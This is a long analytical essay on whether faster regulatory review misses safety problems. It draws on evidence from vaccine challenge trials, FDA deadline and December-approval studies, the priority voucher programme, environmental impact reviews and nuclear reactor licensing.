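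The obvious objection to challenge trials is that doctors gave typhoid to healthy adults in Oxford who had nothing to gain medically, whereas the Nepalese children caught it from their surroundings. Some harms are also hard to predict. Two people in the MVA-BN-RSV challenge trial developed inflammation of the heart muscle, without symptoms, probably caused by the virus they had been given. Large payments may also lead people who need money to accept risks that others would refuse.

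Potential volunteers take these objections seriously but do not reject challenge trials. Kestelyn's *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, published in September 2026, reports on a survey of 242 medical and public health students in Vietnam. The students found challenge trials less acceptable than ordinary trials, and some worried about stigma and their families' reactions. They were more willing to take part if researchers guaranteed treatment and long-term compensation for any harm.

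The case for deliberate infection is strongest when doctors have a reliable cure and many people will catch the disease while a field trial runs. Typhoid meets both conditions, but COVID-19 in 2020 met only the second, so it was especially important to restrict the study to young adults.

### What regulators accept

A vaccine against whooping cough (pertussis) is the most important test of regulators' views. In *Introduction*, Kaslow (2024), then head of the FDA's vaccines office, told the agency's vaccine advisers that field trials of new pertussis vaccines may not be feasible. Most people already have some protection from older vaccines, and outbreaks come at irregular intervals. There is also no blood test that can substitute for measuring protection directly.

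The advisers agreed in September 2024 that a large enough challenge trial could test whether such a vaccine works, with cough as the endpoint. They had more doubts about *colonisation*, the presence of living bacteria in the nose and throat, whether or not the person is ill. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes 186th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2024), they thought researchers might need to do more work before using colonisation as a surrogate for disease. They also questioned how well results in adults would apply to children and how long protection would last.

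The American company ILiAD Biotechnologies is now trying this route with BPZE1, a nasal spray. In its first challenge trial, 12 of 20 vaccinated adults had no detectable colonisation, compared with 4 of 16 on placebo, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Whooping cough nasal vaccine shows promise in phase II trial*. Researchers control the dose of bacteria in a challenge trial, but Fierce Biotech's *ILiAD says homer hit in whooping cough vaccine challenge trial* reported that an early group had received too weak a dose, so the company based its main claim on an analysis that left out some people.

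The phase 3 challenge trial compares BPZE1 with the standard booster in more than 500 adults. ILiAD Biotechnologies expects results in 2027, according to OINDPnews' *Iliad Biotechnologies raises $115 million for development of BPZE1 intranasal pertussis vaccine* (2026). If the FDA approves BPZE1, it could become the first vaccine licensed based on two challenge trials. The company's application to the British government describes a study of colonisation, immune response and safety, so the trial relies on the endpoint that the FDA's advisers trusted less. For children, the company has antibody results from 366 participants aged 6 to 17, but no challenge trial. Unvaccinated infants, who suffer most from whooping cough, would have to benefit indirectly, through older people who no longer pass it on.

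Challenge trials are harder to run under American rules than under British or European ones. The FDA treats the infecting microbe as an experimental drug, so researchers must produce it to the manufacturing standards for medicines, and tests for contamination take up to a month. Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison want lighter manufacturing rules, genetic sequencing that would cut those tests to days, and formal guidance on when challenge data can prove that a vaccine works. The first two changes would mostly reduce waiting, provided sequencing finds contaminants as reliably as the older tests, which early studies suggest it can.

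In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft of its guidance on proving that a drug or vaccine works. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the draft clarifies how companies can rely on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence. A challenge trial could plausibly serve as either the main trial or the confirmatory evidence. The health department, however, has moved toward stricter safety testing. A spokesperson said in May 2025 that all new vaccines would go through placebo-controlled safety trials before approval, according to Avalere Health's *New Clinical Trial Requirements Could Affect Vaccine Development*. Under that policy, a company that proved efficacy in a few weeks could still spend much longer testing safety.

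More countries are building the capacity for challenge trials. *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Canadian researchers began the country's first influenza challenge study, in Montreal and Halifax.

### A filter or a replacement?

Challenge trials are good at identifying vaccines that don't protect anyone. Companies have dropped several vaccines against Shigella, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after disappointing challenge results. For some types of malaria vaccine, *Malaria vaccine research and development* recommends that researchers start a field trial only after the vaccine reaches a set level of efficacy in a challenge trial.

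Screening vaccines with challenge trials would become more valuable if AI produced many more candidates. Suppose researchers have 20 typhoid vaccines, of which four work. Field trials of all 20, at the size calculated above, would need 360,000 people, while challenge trials would need 1,200. With the usual 80% power and 2.5% false-positive rate, three or four vaccines would pass the challenge trials, nearly all of them effective, and field trials of those would need at most 72,000 people. On average, the challenge trials would wrongly reject about one of the four effective vaccines. The typhoid results suggest that too high a challenge dose would make this error more common.

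If regulators approved vaccines on challenge data alone, they would miss other faults. A side effect that affects one person in 100 would probably not have shown up among the 41 people who got the new typhoid vaccine in Oxford. Researchers also tend to exclude from challenge trials the frail patients who most need protection, and the single laboratory strain they use may differ from the strains in circulation.

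Challenge trials can test whether a vaccine's protection fades, but not quickly. To find out whether a vaccine still works after two years, researchers have to vaccinate people and wait two years before infecting them. Infecting people deliberately saves only the time they would take to catch the disease naturally. In Vaxchora's main challenge trial, the longest interval between vaccination and infection was three months, which is enough for most travellers but not for people who live where cholera is common.

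Regulators could fill many of these gaps by requiring a large safety trial before approval and a field study afterwards. This would still be faster than waiting for field results, but it depends on companies completing the later study, and they have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval.

Challenge trials aren't an option for most diseases. Researchers can ethically infect people only with something that they can cure or that reliably clears up by itself. For tuberculosis, they could measure whether volunteers become infected but couldn't let them develop the disease. Cancer, Alzheimer's disease and osteoporosis have no microbe that researchers could give to volunteers, so trials of drugs for them still have to wait for tumours to grow, memory to decline and bones to break.

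## Faster review compared with slower review

Challenge trials let researchers collect evidence more quickly. FDA staff still have to examine that evidence when a company applies for approval, and they review some drugs faster than others. If rushing makes them miss problems, the drugs they rushed should turn out to be less safe after approval.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no binding deadline for reviewing a new drug. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act made drug companies pay towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency promised to decide at least 90% of applications on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and has been 10 since 1997. If the agency missed too many deadlines, it risked losing fees that paid its reviewers' salaries.

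Reviewers responded to the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen by more than 90%. There was no such peak before 1992.

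Daniel Carpenter, who led that study, had already published a safety comparison with two colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs, looking for those that left the market for safety reasons or later received a boxed warning, the strongest warning on a drug's label. They originally found severe safety problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. FDA staff couldn't reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, compared with 5% of 226 others.

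Those percentages come to about 13 and 11 drugs. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had a problem, so the dispute is over roughly nine drugs in 13 years. A few contested warnings can greatly change a result based on so few drugs.

The 2012 study followed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority review, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the second figure is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problems arise at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks. A rushed reviewer may therefore be right to approve a drug but leave out a warning that doctors need.

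Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, has disputed this work for years. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety* reports that the 2012 analysis used data with clear errors and left out obvious confounders. With both corrected, it found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli also worked on *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues), which found no significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But the law brought in money for staff as well as deadlines, and the FDA's drug centre more than doubled its workforce between 1981 and 2005, so the additional reviewers could have offset the effects of faster review.

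Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, objected in 2008 that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before a deadline. In Carpenter's corrected figures, only 28% do. The two sides may have measured review time differently. When a company resubmits an application that the FDA turned down, the agency gets a new deadline, but Carpenter counts from the first submission.

A third group, Downing and colleagues (2017), has since tested the link in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and, over a median of 11.7 years, counted three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. These affected 32% of the products. Events were more common among products approved near a deadline, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found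 in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. They were also more common among biological medicines, psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval.

Downing's team found fewer events, however, among products whose whole review took less than 200 days. This is compatible with the deadline result. Some reviews are short because the application is clear and the reviewers have no more questions, but reviewers near a deadline may have to decide before they have resolved all of theirs.

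### Urgent drugs are often riskier drugs

The simplest comparison, between drugs on a fast route and drugs on the ordinary one, is also the least reliable, because the drugs themselves differ. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues against short reviews in its *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, citing a 2017 study in which drugs approved through expedited routes had a 48% higher rate of safety-related label changes. But drugs qualify for priority review by treating serious conditions or improving on existing treatments. Doctors accept more inherent risk in a drug for a serious condition, as FDA officials pointed out in research that RAPS described.

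A difference of that size could appear even if reviewers were equally careful with every drug. Suppose 10% of urgent drugs and 5% of ordinary drugs later need a safety warning. If urgent drugs make up 70% of the fast route and 20% of the slow route, 8.5% of drugs on the fast route will need a warning, compared with 6% on the slow route. The fast route's rate is 42% higher only because more of its drugs are urgent.

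The deadline studies partly avoid this problem, because priority and ordinary drugs each have a deadline, and Carpenter's team found similar safety effects in both groups. A subtler form of it remains, because a drug with awkward data is more likely to keep reviewers busy until the deadline, and the same data may point to a danger that emerges later. Statistical controls for priority status and novelty wouldn't remove that.

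FDA staff have also asked whether reviewers could have foreseen the later problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that drugs with priority review or an initial boxed warning had more serious safety events after approval. Most other easily quantified information did not predict these events, and the team concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have detected the problems. If so, catching them would require observing more patients, and more examination wouldn't help much. But the study tested information that is easy to quantify, and a good reviewer may notice something that nobody had thought to turn into a variable, such as an odd cluster of liver results.

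Faster review doesn't always mean less examination. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites a study of the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, in which agency staff advise drug companies more closely during their trials. Drugs in the programme completed development faster, with no sign that they were less safe.

### The December rush

Comparing approvals by date is a cleaner test, because a drug's urgency has little to do with whether its review ends in December. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. No law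 sets these dates as deadlines, and regulators seem to be finishing pending reviews before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects in both America and Europe. The difference was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

Cohen and colleagues tested two explanations other than rushed review. December drugs were no more novel than others and had spent no longer under review, which suggests that regulators weren't saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs *due* for a decision in December were no less safe, which suggests that companies weren't timing risky applications to arrive during the rush. Only the drugs that regulators actually approved in December had more reports.

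The result has weaknesses. Reports of adverse effects depend on how many people take a drug and whether anyone reports the effects, although the result held up when the researchers allowed for market size. It was only borderline significant in the most demanding American comparison. The researchers also estimate that rushed reviews cost at least 1,400 lives a year. They multiply 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, treat 20% of those reports as excess, and count the 7.6% of the excess reports that involve a death. But a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, so this estimate is much less reliable than the result itself.

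Still, this is the best evidence that examination catches something. Drugs approved in December spent at least as long at the agency as others, but the agency seems to have checked them less well, probably because they got less attention in the last few weeks. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a break would get one more look in early January. That would delay each drug by a few weeks at most.

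The study doesn't claim that stricter review would be better overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, less careful review in December could do more good than harm by letting useful drugs through, and the researchers couldn't measure how much patients gained.

### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced a much larger cut in review time. A company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher would get a decision in one to two months instead of the usual six or ten. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* explains that the usual period begins only when the FDA accepts an application. Before that, staff normally spend up to 60 days checking that nothing essential is missing.

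Products could qualify by responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative therapy or meeting a large unmet need. They could also qualify through American manufacturing or lower prices, neither of which bears on whether a drug is safe. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million.

According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, voucher drugs had to meet the usual standards. Companies could submit parts of an application early, and review teams made independent recommendations, which they then discussed with a council of senior officials. By the FDA's account, the ordinary review centre made the final decision. But Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reports that current and former staff said senior leaders voted on approvals and the reviewers had no vote.

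#### Delays in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that reviewers had delayed two voucher drugs over safety and efficacy concerns. One was Tzield, a diabetes drug that Sanofi already sold and wanted to offer to patients with late-stage type 1 diabetes. Reviewers had planned a decision for 21 November 2025 but put it off by more than a month because of a death they considered related to treatment. They also asked about other serious reactions, including a seizure and a blood clot.

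The other drug was bitopertin, which had failed in schizophrenia years earlier. Disc Medicine was now developing it for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. Reviewers doubted whether time in the sun without pain, a secondary goal of the trials, was a sound enough measure of benefit. They also wanted to know whether people might abuse the drug. Disc's chief executive replied that the drug sharply reduced the toxic substance behind the disease, and this reduction was the trials' main goal. The review was delayed by two weeks, to 10 February.

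Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays "a very good sign". They show that staff could still delay a review. But Tzield is a complicated example, because a senior official seems to have been stricter than the staff. Public Citizen cites a memo in which the acting head of the FDA's drug centre said his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career staff on Tzield. According to the headline of a BioCentury article about the memo, the predecessor had blocked the approval. Critics had mostly feared that political appointees would approve drugs too easily.

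#### The weight-loss pill

Eli Lilly's application for its weight-loss pill, orforglipron, put more pressure on reviewers. According to Perrone, Lilly wanted the 60-day completeness check done in one week and accepted two. One person involved said key data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing. When reviewers objected, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

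That could be sensible, since some required paperwork has little to do with whether a drug is safe. But someone who has examined the application closely should decide which requirements matter, and the reviewers who had done so objected.

Two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because of doubts about its legality, according to Perrone's sources. One was Sara Brenner, the agency's principal deputy commissioner at the time.

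#### Critics and defenders

Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until April 2025, called the two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). He argued that a few more months for a thorough review is reasonable when a drug takes 7 to 12 years to develop. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, said the FDA lacked the resources to do its usual detailed review in one or two months. About a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left in the previous year.

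Stein's comparison is fair to reviewers, but it doesn't justify any particular number of months. If reviewers find nothing in an extra month, patients still wait a month longer for the drug, whether it took three years to develop or twelve. It is more useful to ask how many hours of work the review needs and whether more people could finish it sooner.

Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under George W. Bush, defended the commissioner's legal power to reorganise reviews, though he expected the programme to be short-lived. Lawrence Liberti, who studies drug regulation at the University of Southern California, made the undisputed point that fast routes shorten reviews. Kate Rawson, an editor at Prevision Policy, said that companies more generally value starting the review as data come in, because this removes idle time between the end of a trial and the application.

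#### Approvals and refusals

The FDA's own list covers nine approvals up to July 2026:

| Approval | Product |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | An antibiotic, to strengthen American manufacturing |
| 26 February 2026 | Second product (unnamed in the list) |
| 5 March | Third product (unnamed in the list) |
| 19 March | A higher dose of semaglutide, for weight loss |
| 1 April | The first entirely new drug, apparently orforglipron |
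| 23 April | A gene therapy for inherited hearing loss |
| 8 May | Seventh product (unnamed in the list) |
| 1 July | A sickle cell gene therapy, for young children |
| 17 July | Enlicitide, a cholesterol pill |

McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 12 approvals from 22 vouchers by November, including daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer. The FDA's list doesn't include review times. According to a Reuters investigation that McGovern summarises, the programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs. However, the daraxonrasib review took about as long as usual for a breakthrough cancer drug.

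Nine drugs were still in the programme. That leaves one voucher unaccounted for, possibly because of a refusal, a withdrawn application or a counting error. Refusals may become harder for outsiders to count, because the FDA also appears to have stopped publishing its refusal letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

After Makary left in May, the FDA disbanded the programme's review council, and career scientists took back control of the timelines. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme and had issued no new vouchers since he left. The health department disputes this and says the pilot continues while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June.

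### What twelve approvals can show

We can't yet tell from the voucher drugs whether a two-month review is less safe. Downing's sample had about one safety event per drug every 21 years. The twelve voucher drugs have had a combined six or seven years on the market since these approvals, so at that rate we would expect about 0.3 events. Even if short reviews had doubled the rate, the chance of seeing no events so far would be better than even.

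Waiting longer would help only a little. Researchers would need about 140 drugs in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 15% rate of severe problems and a 5% rate.

The drugs were also not chosen at random. Perrone's sources said that FDA staff picked some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly. Several later vouchers went to companies that had agreed to cut their prices. Semaglutide was already in use at another dose, and the sickle cell therapy in older patients, so reviewers knew a lot about both. If all twelve drugs turn out to be safe, that will be weak evidence of how well a two-month review would work for a new drug with a new mechanism.

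By January 2026, at least seven voucher drugs had entered review, and four of them had missed their original dates. Reviewers often needed longer than promised, even though staff had chosen the applications partly because they were easy.

Late warnings can come from patients already taking a drug, as they did with Tzield. The seizure and the blood clot happened in December 2024 and May 2025, after the drug's launch, so reviewers could not have learned of them by reading the original trials. An entirely new drug would have had no such patients to observe.

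### Trials that report in real time

Other reforms aim to shorten the delays around the review without changing the review itself. In an ordinary trial, hospitals send results to the company, which cleans and analyses them and then submits them to the FDA. In the real-time pilot of April 2026, the FDA receives agreed signals on safety and efficacy while the trial is running. The first two trials test an AstraZeneca drug for lymphoma and an Amgen drug for small cell lung cancer. Paradigm Health handled the AstraZeneca data, and officials said they had validated those signals, according to Axios.

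Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's AI chief, said the approach might save 20 to 40% of total trial time. Testing in people takes about 95 months on average, so that would save 19 to 38 months. But by Roland's count, all the gaps between trials came to 17 months in 2024. Reaching even Walsh's lowest figure would require savings elsewhere, such as faster enrolment or shorter trials, and shorter trials allow less time for observation.

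Real-time data should help with safety. If several patients at different hospitals develop the same liver problem, the FDA could notice it months earlier. Efficacy is harder to judge, because each check of the data gives a useless drug another chance to look good by luck. Suppose the FDA checked a trial at five evenly spaced points and could approve the drug at any of them, using the ordinary 2.5% threshold each time. A useless drug would pass about 7% of the time. Statisticians can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for each early check, but they have to set it before the data arrive. Setting it in advance is especially important because Walsh is interested in deciding on less information.

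### Operation Trialblazer

The health department's plan for early trials mixes reductions in waiting with reductions in evidence, although HHS presents them all as removing unnecessary burden:

| Proposal | What it would reduce |
|---|---|
| One ethics board for a trial at many hospitals, instead of one at each | Waiting and repeated examination |
| An online tracker that tells companies when the FDA has finished with a change to the trial plan | Waiting |
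| Less data before phase 1 on how long the drug keeps in storage | Observation of the product |
| Toxicity tests in one animal species instead of two, where the risk seems low | Observation in animals |
| Outside institutions that help companies prepare and check their applications | Examination by FDA staff |

The tracker is the easiest to support because telling companies whether anyone has looked at a trial change doesn't harm patients. Companies don't always have to wait for the FDA before making a change, but many do because they don't have this information.

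HHS also has a good case on storage data. Some companies submit more than six months of data for a trial that will last a few weeks, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the trial. HHS expects clearer rules of this kind to save companies 6 to 12 months.

The department's claim that duplicate ethics reviews bring no corresponding benefit to participants is probably too strong. A second board may notice a risk that the first one missed, just as a second reviewer finds extra errors in a paper. But the twentieth board to read the same document will rarely find anything new, and one board with more time could do better than twenty that each skim it.

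The outside institutions need the most care because they would both help companies develop applications and review them. They would include universities, hospital networks, contract research firms and regulatory advisers. An adviser who helped write an application is badly placed to find its faults and might lose business by being strict. The FDA would keep the final decision, so the risk depends largely on whether its staff treat the outside review as a substitute for their own.

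Faster approval also can't fix a bad trial. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, made this point in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026). His company sells AI-based help with trial design, but the department's own figures support his point. In one HHS study, 45% of changes to trial plans were somewhat or completely avoidable.

### Australia's notification scheme

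Most early-stage trials in Australia need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, under a notification scheme that Teslo wants to copy. HHS reports that trials there begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol, while American ethics reviews and contract talks can take up to 13 months.

The FDA's 30-day check, which HHS describes as comparable to Australia's, explains little of that gap. Even if the United States copied the notification scheme exactly, most of the delay would remain unless hospitals and ethics boards also worked faster. A country where they did could keep the regulator's 30-day check and still get most of Australia's speed.

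Dropping the check would be riskier for some drugs than for others. An ethics committee can judge a small change to a familiar type of pill about as well as a regulator can. But for a new kind of gene therapy, the committee may have no specialist toxicologist and no access to confidential data on similar products that have harmed people. FDA reviewers see applications from competing companies, so they can recognise a danger that no single committee would know about.

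HHS compares the two countries on speed. Comparing safety would be much harder, because serious injuries in early trials are uncommon. If one volunteer in 1,000 were seriously harmed under one system and two in 1,000 under the other, researchers would need about 23,500 volunteers in each country, or 470 trials of 50 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials would also have to involve similar drugs, since companies may test their simpler products in the country with the lighter review.

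## What the records of environmental and nuclear permitting show

Researchers studying permitting cannot compare the same mine built with and without a long review. Drug trials allow a closer comparison, because countries that regulate them differently still test similar drugs. For permitting, researchers have to rely on agency files, a few audits of old predictions, and court rulings, which show how long a review took much more clearly than which errors it caught.

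### How long environmental reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), timed 1,903 full impact statements for its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For statements finished in 2019, the median time from the first public notice to the final document was 3.6 years. By 2024 it was 2.2 years, and 41% of statements took two years or less, the limit Congress set in 2023. A few took far longer, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years.

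Agencies handle about 99% of cases with a shorter form of review. Environmental assessments at the transport department, for example, averaged 9.6 months in 2021–23.

Nobody can divide those 2.2 years into time spent examining and time spent waiting, because agencies haven't consistently recorded when they stopped work on a statement. The data do show one period of waiting, between the final statement and the decision. Agencies generally have to wait 30 days, but the median gap is 2.8 months. The Council didn't test whether the quicker statements of 2024 missed more than the slower ones of 2019.

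Bennon and Wilson argue, in a passage quoted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), that the length of a review seems to depend less on the likely damage than on whether anyone with money and a motive to sue opposes the project. Agencies respond with "litigation proofing", which is why contentious studies can run to thousands of pages, although official guidance has recommended page limits since 1978. Staff spend that time working rather than waiting, but they are looking for what a judge might fault, which may not be what could go wrong on the site.

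### Who sues, and who wins

Opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450, according to Ruple's study of 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* re-examines. But *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that among projects with a full impact statement, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects went to court.

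Both figures can be right. If agencies make 100,000 decisions and 1,000 of them need a full statement, a rate of one lawsuit per 450 decisions gives 222 lawsuits. If all of those lawsuits concern full statements, 22% of the statements face a suit.

Agencies usually win NEPA lawsuits. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 NEPA rulings by federal appeals courts in 2025, and agencies prevailed in 71% of the substantive cases, or 81% counting partial wins. Courts also mostly sided with agencies in solar and wind cases, but the losing side appealed in most of them, so a developer who won could still face more delay.

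The litigation data are patchy. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, analysed 387 appeals cases in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, objected that many suits end in district court without an appeal. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) described the follow-up as better but criticised it for drawing sweeping conclusions despite its acknowledged limits.

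Even a complete record of lawsuits wouldn't show what share of flawed decisions the courts catch. If opponents sue over one decision in 450 and win a quarter of the time, judges overturn about one decision in 1,800. If 1% of decisions were seriously flawed, the courts would catch one of the 18 in every 1,800. Judges also don't redo the science, so a harmless project can lose over a procedural fault while a damaging one wins.

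Ruple's study found that the more time agencies spent on impact statements, the less often opponents sued over them. This is a little surprising, since controversial projects tend to take longer and also attract lawsuits, which should produce the opposite pattern. Extra time may produce sounder documents, but the pattern could also come from differences between agencies, which handle very different projects.

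### Predictions, and what reviews changed

An impact statement is a set of forecasts, but few people have checked whether those forecasts came true. In the best-known audit, from Australia, Ralf Buckley compared quantified predictions with monitoring data and reported in 1991 that the predictions were 44% accurate on average, meaning a typical forecast was off by a factor of about two. Forecasts were less accurate where the actual impact was more severe than expected. American agencies rarely collect the data for a similar test, and in 2014 the Government Accountability Office found little information on the costs or benefits of NEPA reviews.

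A poor forecast can still lead to a better project if someone changes the plan while preparing the forecast. Ruple and Mark Capone compared oil and gas proposals in the Mountain West with the versions that agencies approved, and found that the approved versions generally had lower predicted impacts. But this comparison also relies on predictions, and a company that expects to make concessions may ask for more than it wants.

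Individual cases are easier to interpret, though people remember them because they are striking.

In 1998 the Department of Energy published a draft environmental impact statement for Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Commenters pointed out that it had neglected wildfire. The department added an analysis of a large fire to the final version, and crews thinned the trees around buildings that held radioactive material. In May 2000 the Cerro Grande fire burned thousands of acres of laboratory land but did not breach those buildings. The commenters who caught the omission knew the forest and had a draft to read. A comment period of some weeks was enough for them to find it, and years of delay would have added nothing.

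The reformers' favourite example of a long review that found no serious problem is the Bayonne Bridge, between New Jersey and Staten Island. The port authority wanted to raise the roadway so that larger container ships could pass beneath it, keeping the existing arch and nearly the same footprint. The review took years and filled thousands of pages, and in 2013 the Coast Guard concluded that the project would have no significant environmental impact. Groups living near the port disagreed, and they sued and lost. They expected bigger ships to bring more diesel trucks through their streets, and some neighbours thought the review had left out this concern, which mattered most to them.

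At Mount Hope, a proposed molybdenum mine in Nevada, the review itself contained the error. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that the existing level of several air pollutants was zero. If the legal limit were 50 units, existing pollution were 15 and the mine added 40, the total of 55 would break the limit, but the bureau's method would count only 40 and the mine would pass. Opponents sued in 2013. The first judge upheld the approval, but an appeals court rejected the assumption in 2016. The bureau approved the mine again in 2019, and in March 2023 another judge threw out that approval too, in *Great Basin Resource Watch, et al v. US DOI, et al* (2023).

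A competent reader could have questioned the zeros in an afternoon, but getting a court to reject them took more than three years, nearly all of it spent on waiting and legal argument.

### Nuclear licensing

Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send a reactor company written questions about how the plant would behave if it lost its coolant or an earthquake struck, and what experiments support the computer models behind the answers. They can keep sending questions until they are satisfied. Building and operating a plant can require separate approvals, so the engineers may see some of the design only at the second stage.

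Permitting reviews do find problems. In 2020, about three years into the review of NuScale's small reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independent advisory committee raised a concern about boron, which the cooling water contains to help control the chain reaction. In some accidents, the water would boil and condense again, leaving the boron behind. If that diluted water flowed back into the core, it could restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that boron would mix into the returning water. The committee found the problem by analyzing the physics of an accident, without having to wait for one to happen.

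In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, arguing that it had become too risk averse, according to Energy Connects' *Bill Gates-Backed TerraPower Wins US Approval for Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. The first prominent result is TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, the NRC accepted the application on 14 May 2024 and planned to finish the safety evaluation in August 2026. It finished about eight months early, on 1 December 2025, and issued the permit in March 2026.

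The order doesn't account for all of that. In February 2025, three months before Trump signed it, the NRC had already moved its target up to June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). When the agency moved the date again in July, it credited both the order and "frequent and productive engagements" with the company. According to C3 News Magazine, those engagements had begun in 2022, so the staff had seen much of the design before the official review started.

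TerraPower also reduced what the NRC had to review by separating the reactor from the equipment that generates electricity. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates the NRC Permitting Process* explains that this let the NRC confine its safety review essentially to the reactor. Designing a plant to be easy to check saves time without making the review less rigorous.

The commission found no safety issue that should block construction, according to Power Magazine. The design may be sound, or the fast review may have overlooked something, and we can't tell which from the speed of the review. TerraPower still needs an operating licence, so the staff will review the design again.

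The agency has also sped up its routine work. The NRC reports that since implementing the order and a 2024 law, it has cut its project estimates by about 40% for schedules and 35% for staff hours, while continuing to meet safety standards. The cut in hours deserves more attention than the cut in schedules. Dropping duplicate paperwork would do no harm, but if all staff hours went into looking for flaws, the detection rate would fall from 63% to 48% on the curve in the first illustration.

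Accident records won't show for a very long time whether faster reviews miss more errors. Suppose weaker review doubled the yearly chance of a severe accident at each reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Over ten years, America's 94 operating reactors would have an expected 0.19 severe accidents instead of 0.09, and most likely there would be none in either case. To find out sooner, the NRC would have to give some finished applications to a second team, or plant errors in a few, as medical journals have done with manuscripts. Fixed deadlines make such a test more urgent, given the FDA's experience with drugs approved just before a deadline.

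### AI-written permit documents

The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that agencies remain responsible for the content of documents that applicants draft. Some agencies are testing AI for their own part of the work. The largest federal project is PermitAI, a set of tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that searches past reviews, sorts public comments and drafts new sections. About 750 people have tested it, and the NRC is among the agencies trying it or preparing to, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI*. Idaho National Laboratory announced in 2025 that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble safety reports for nuclear licence applications.

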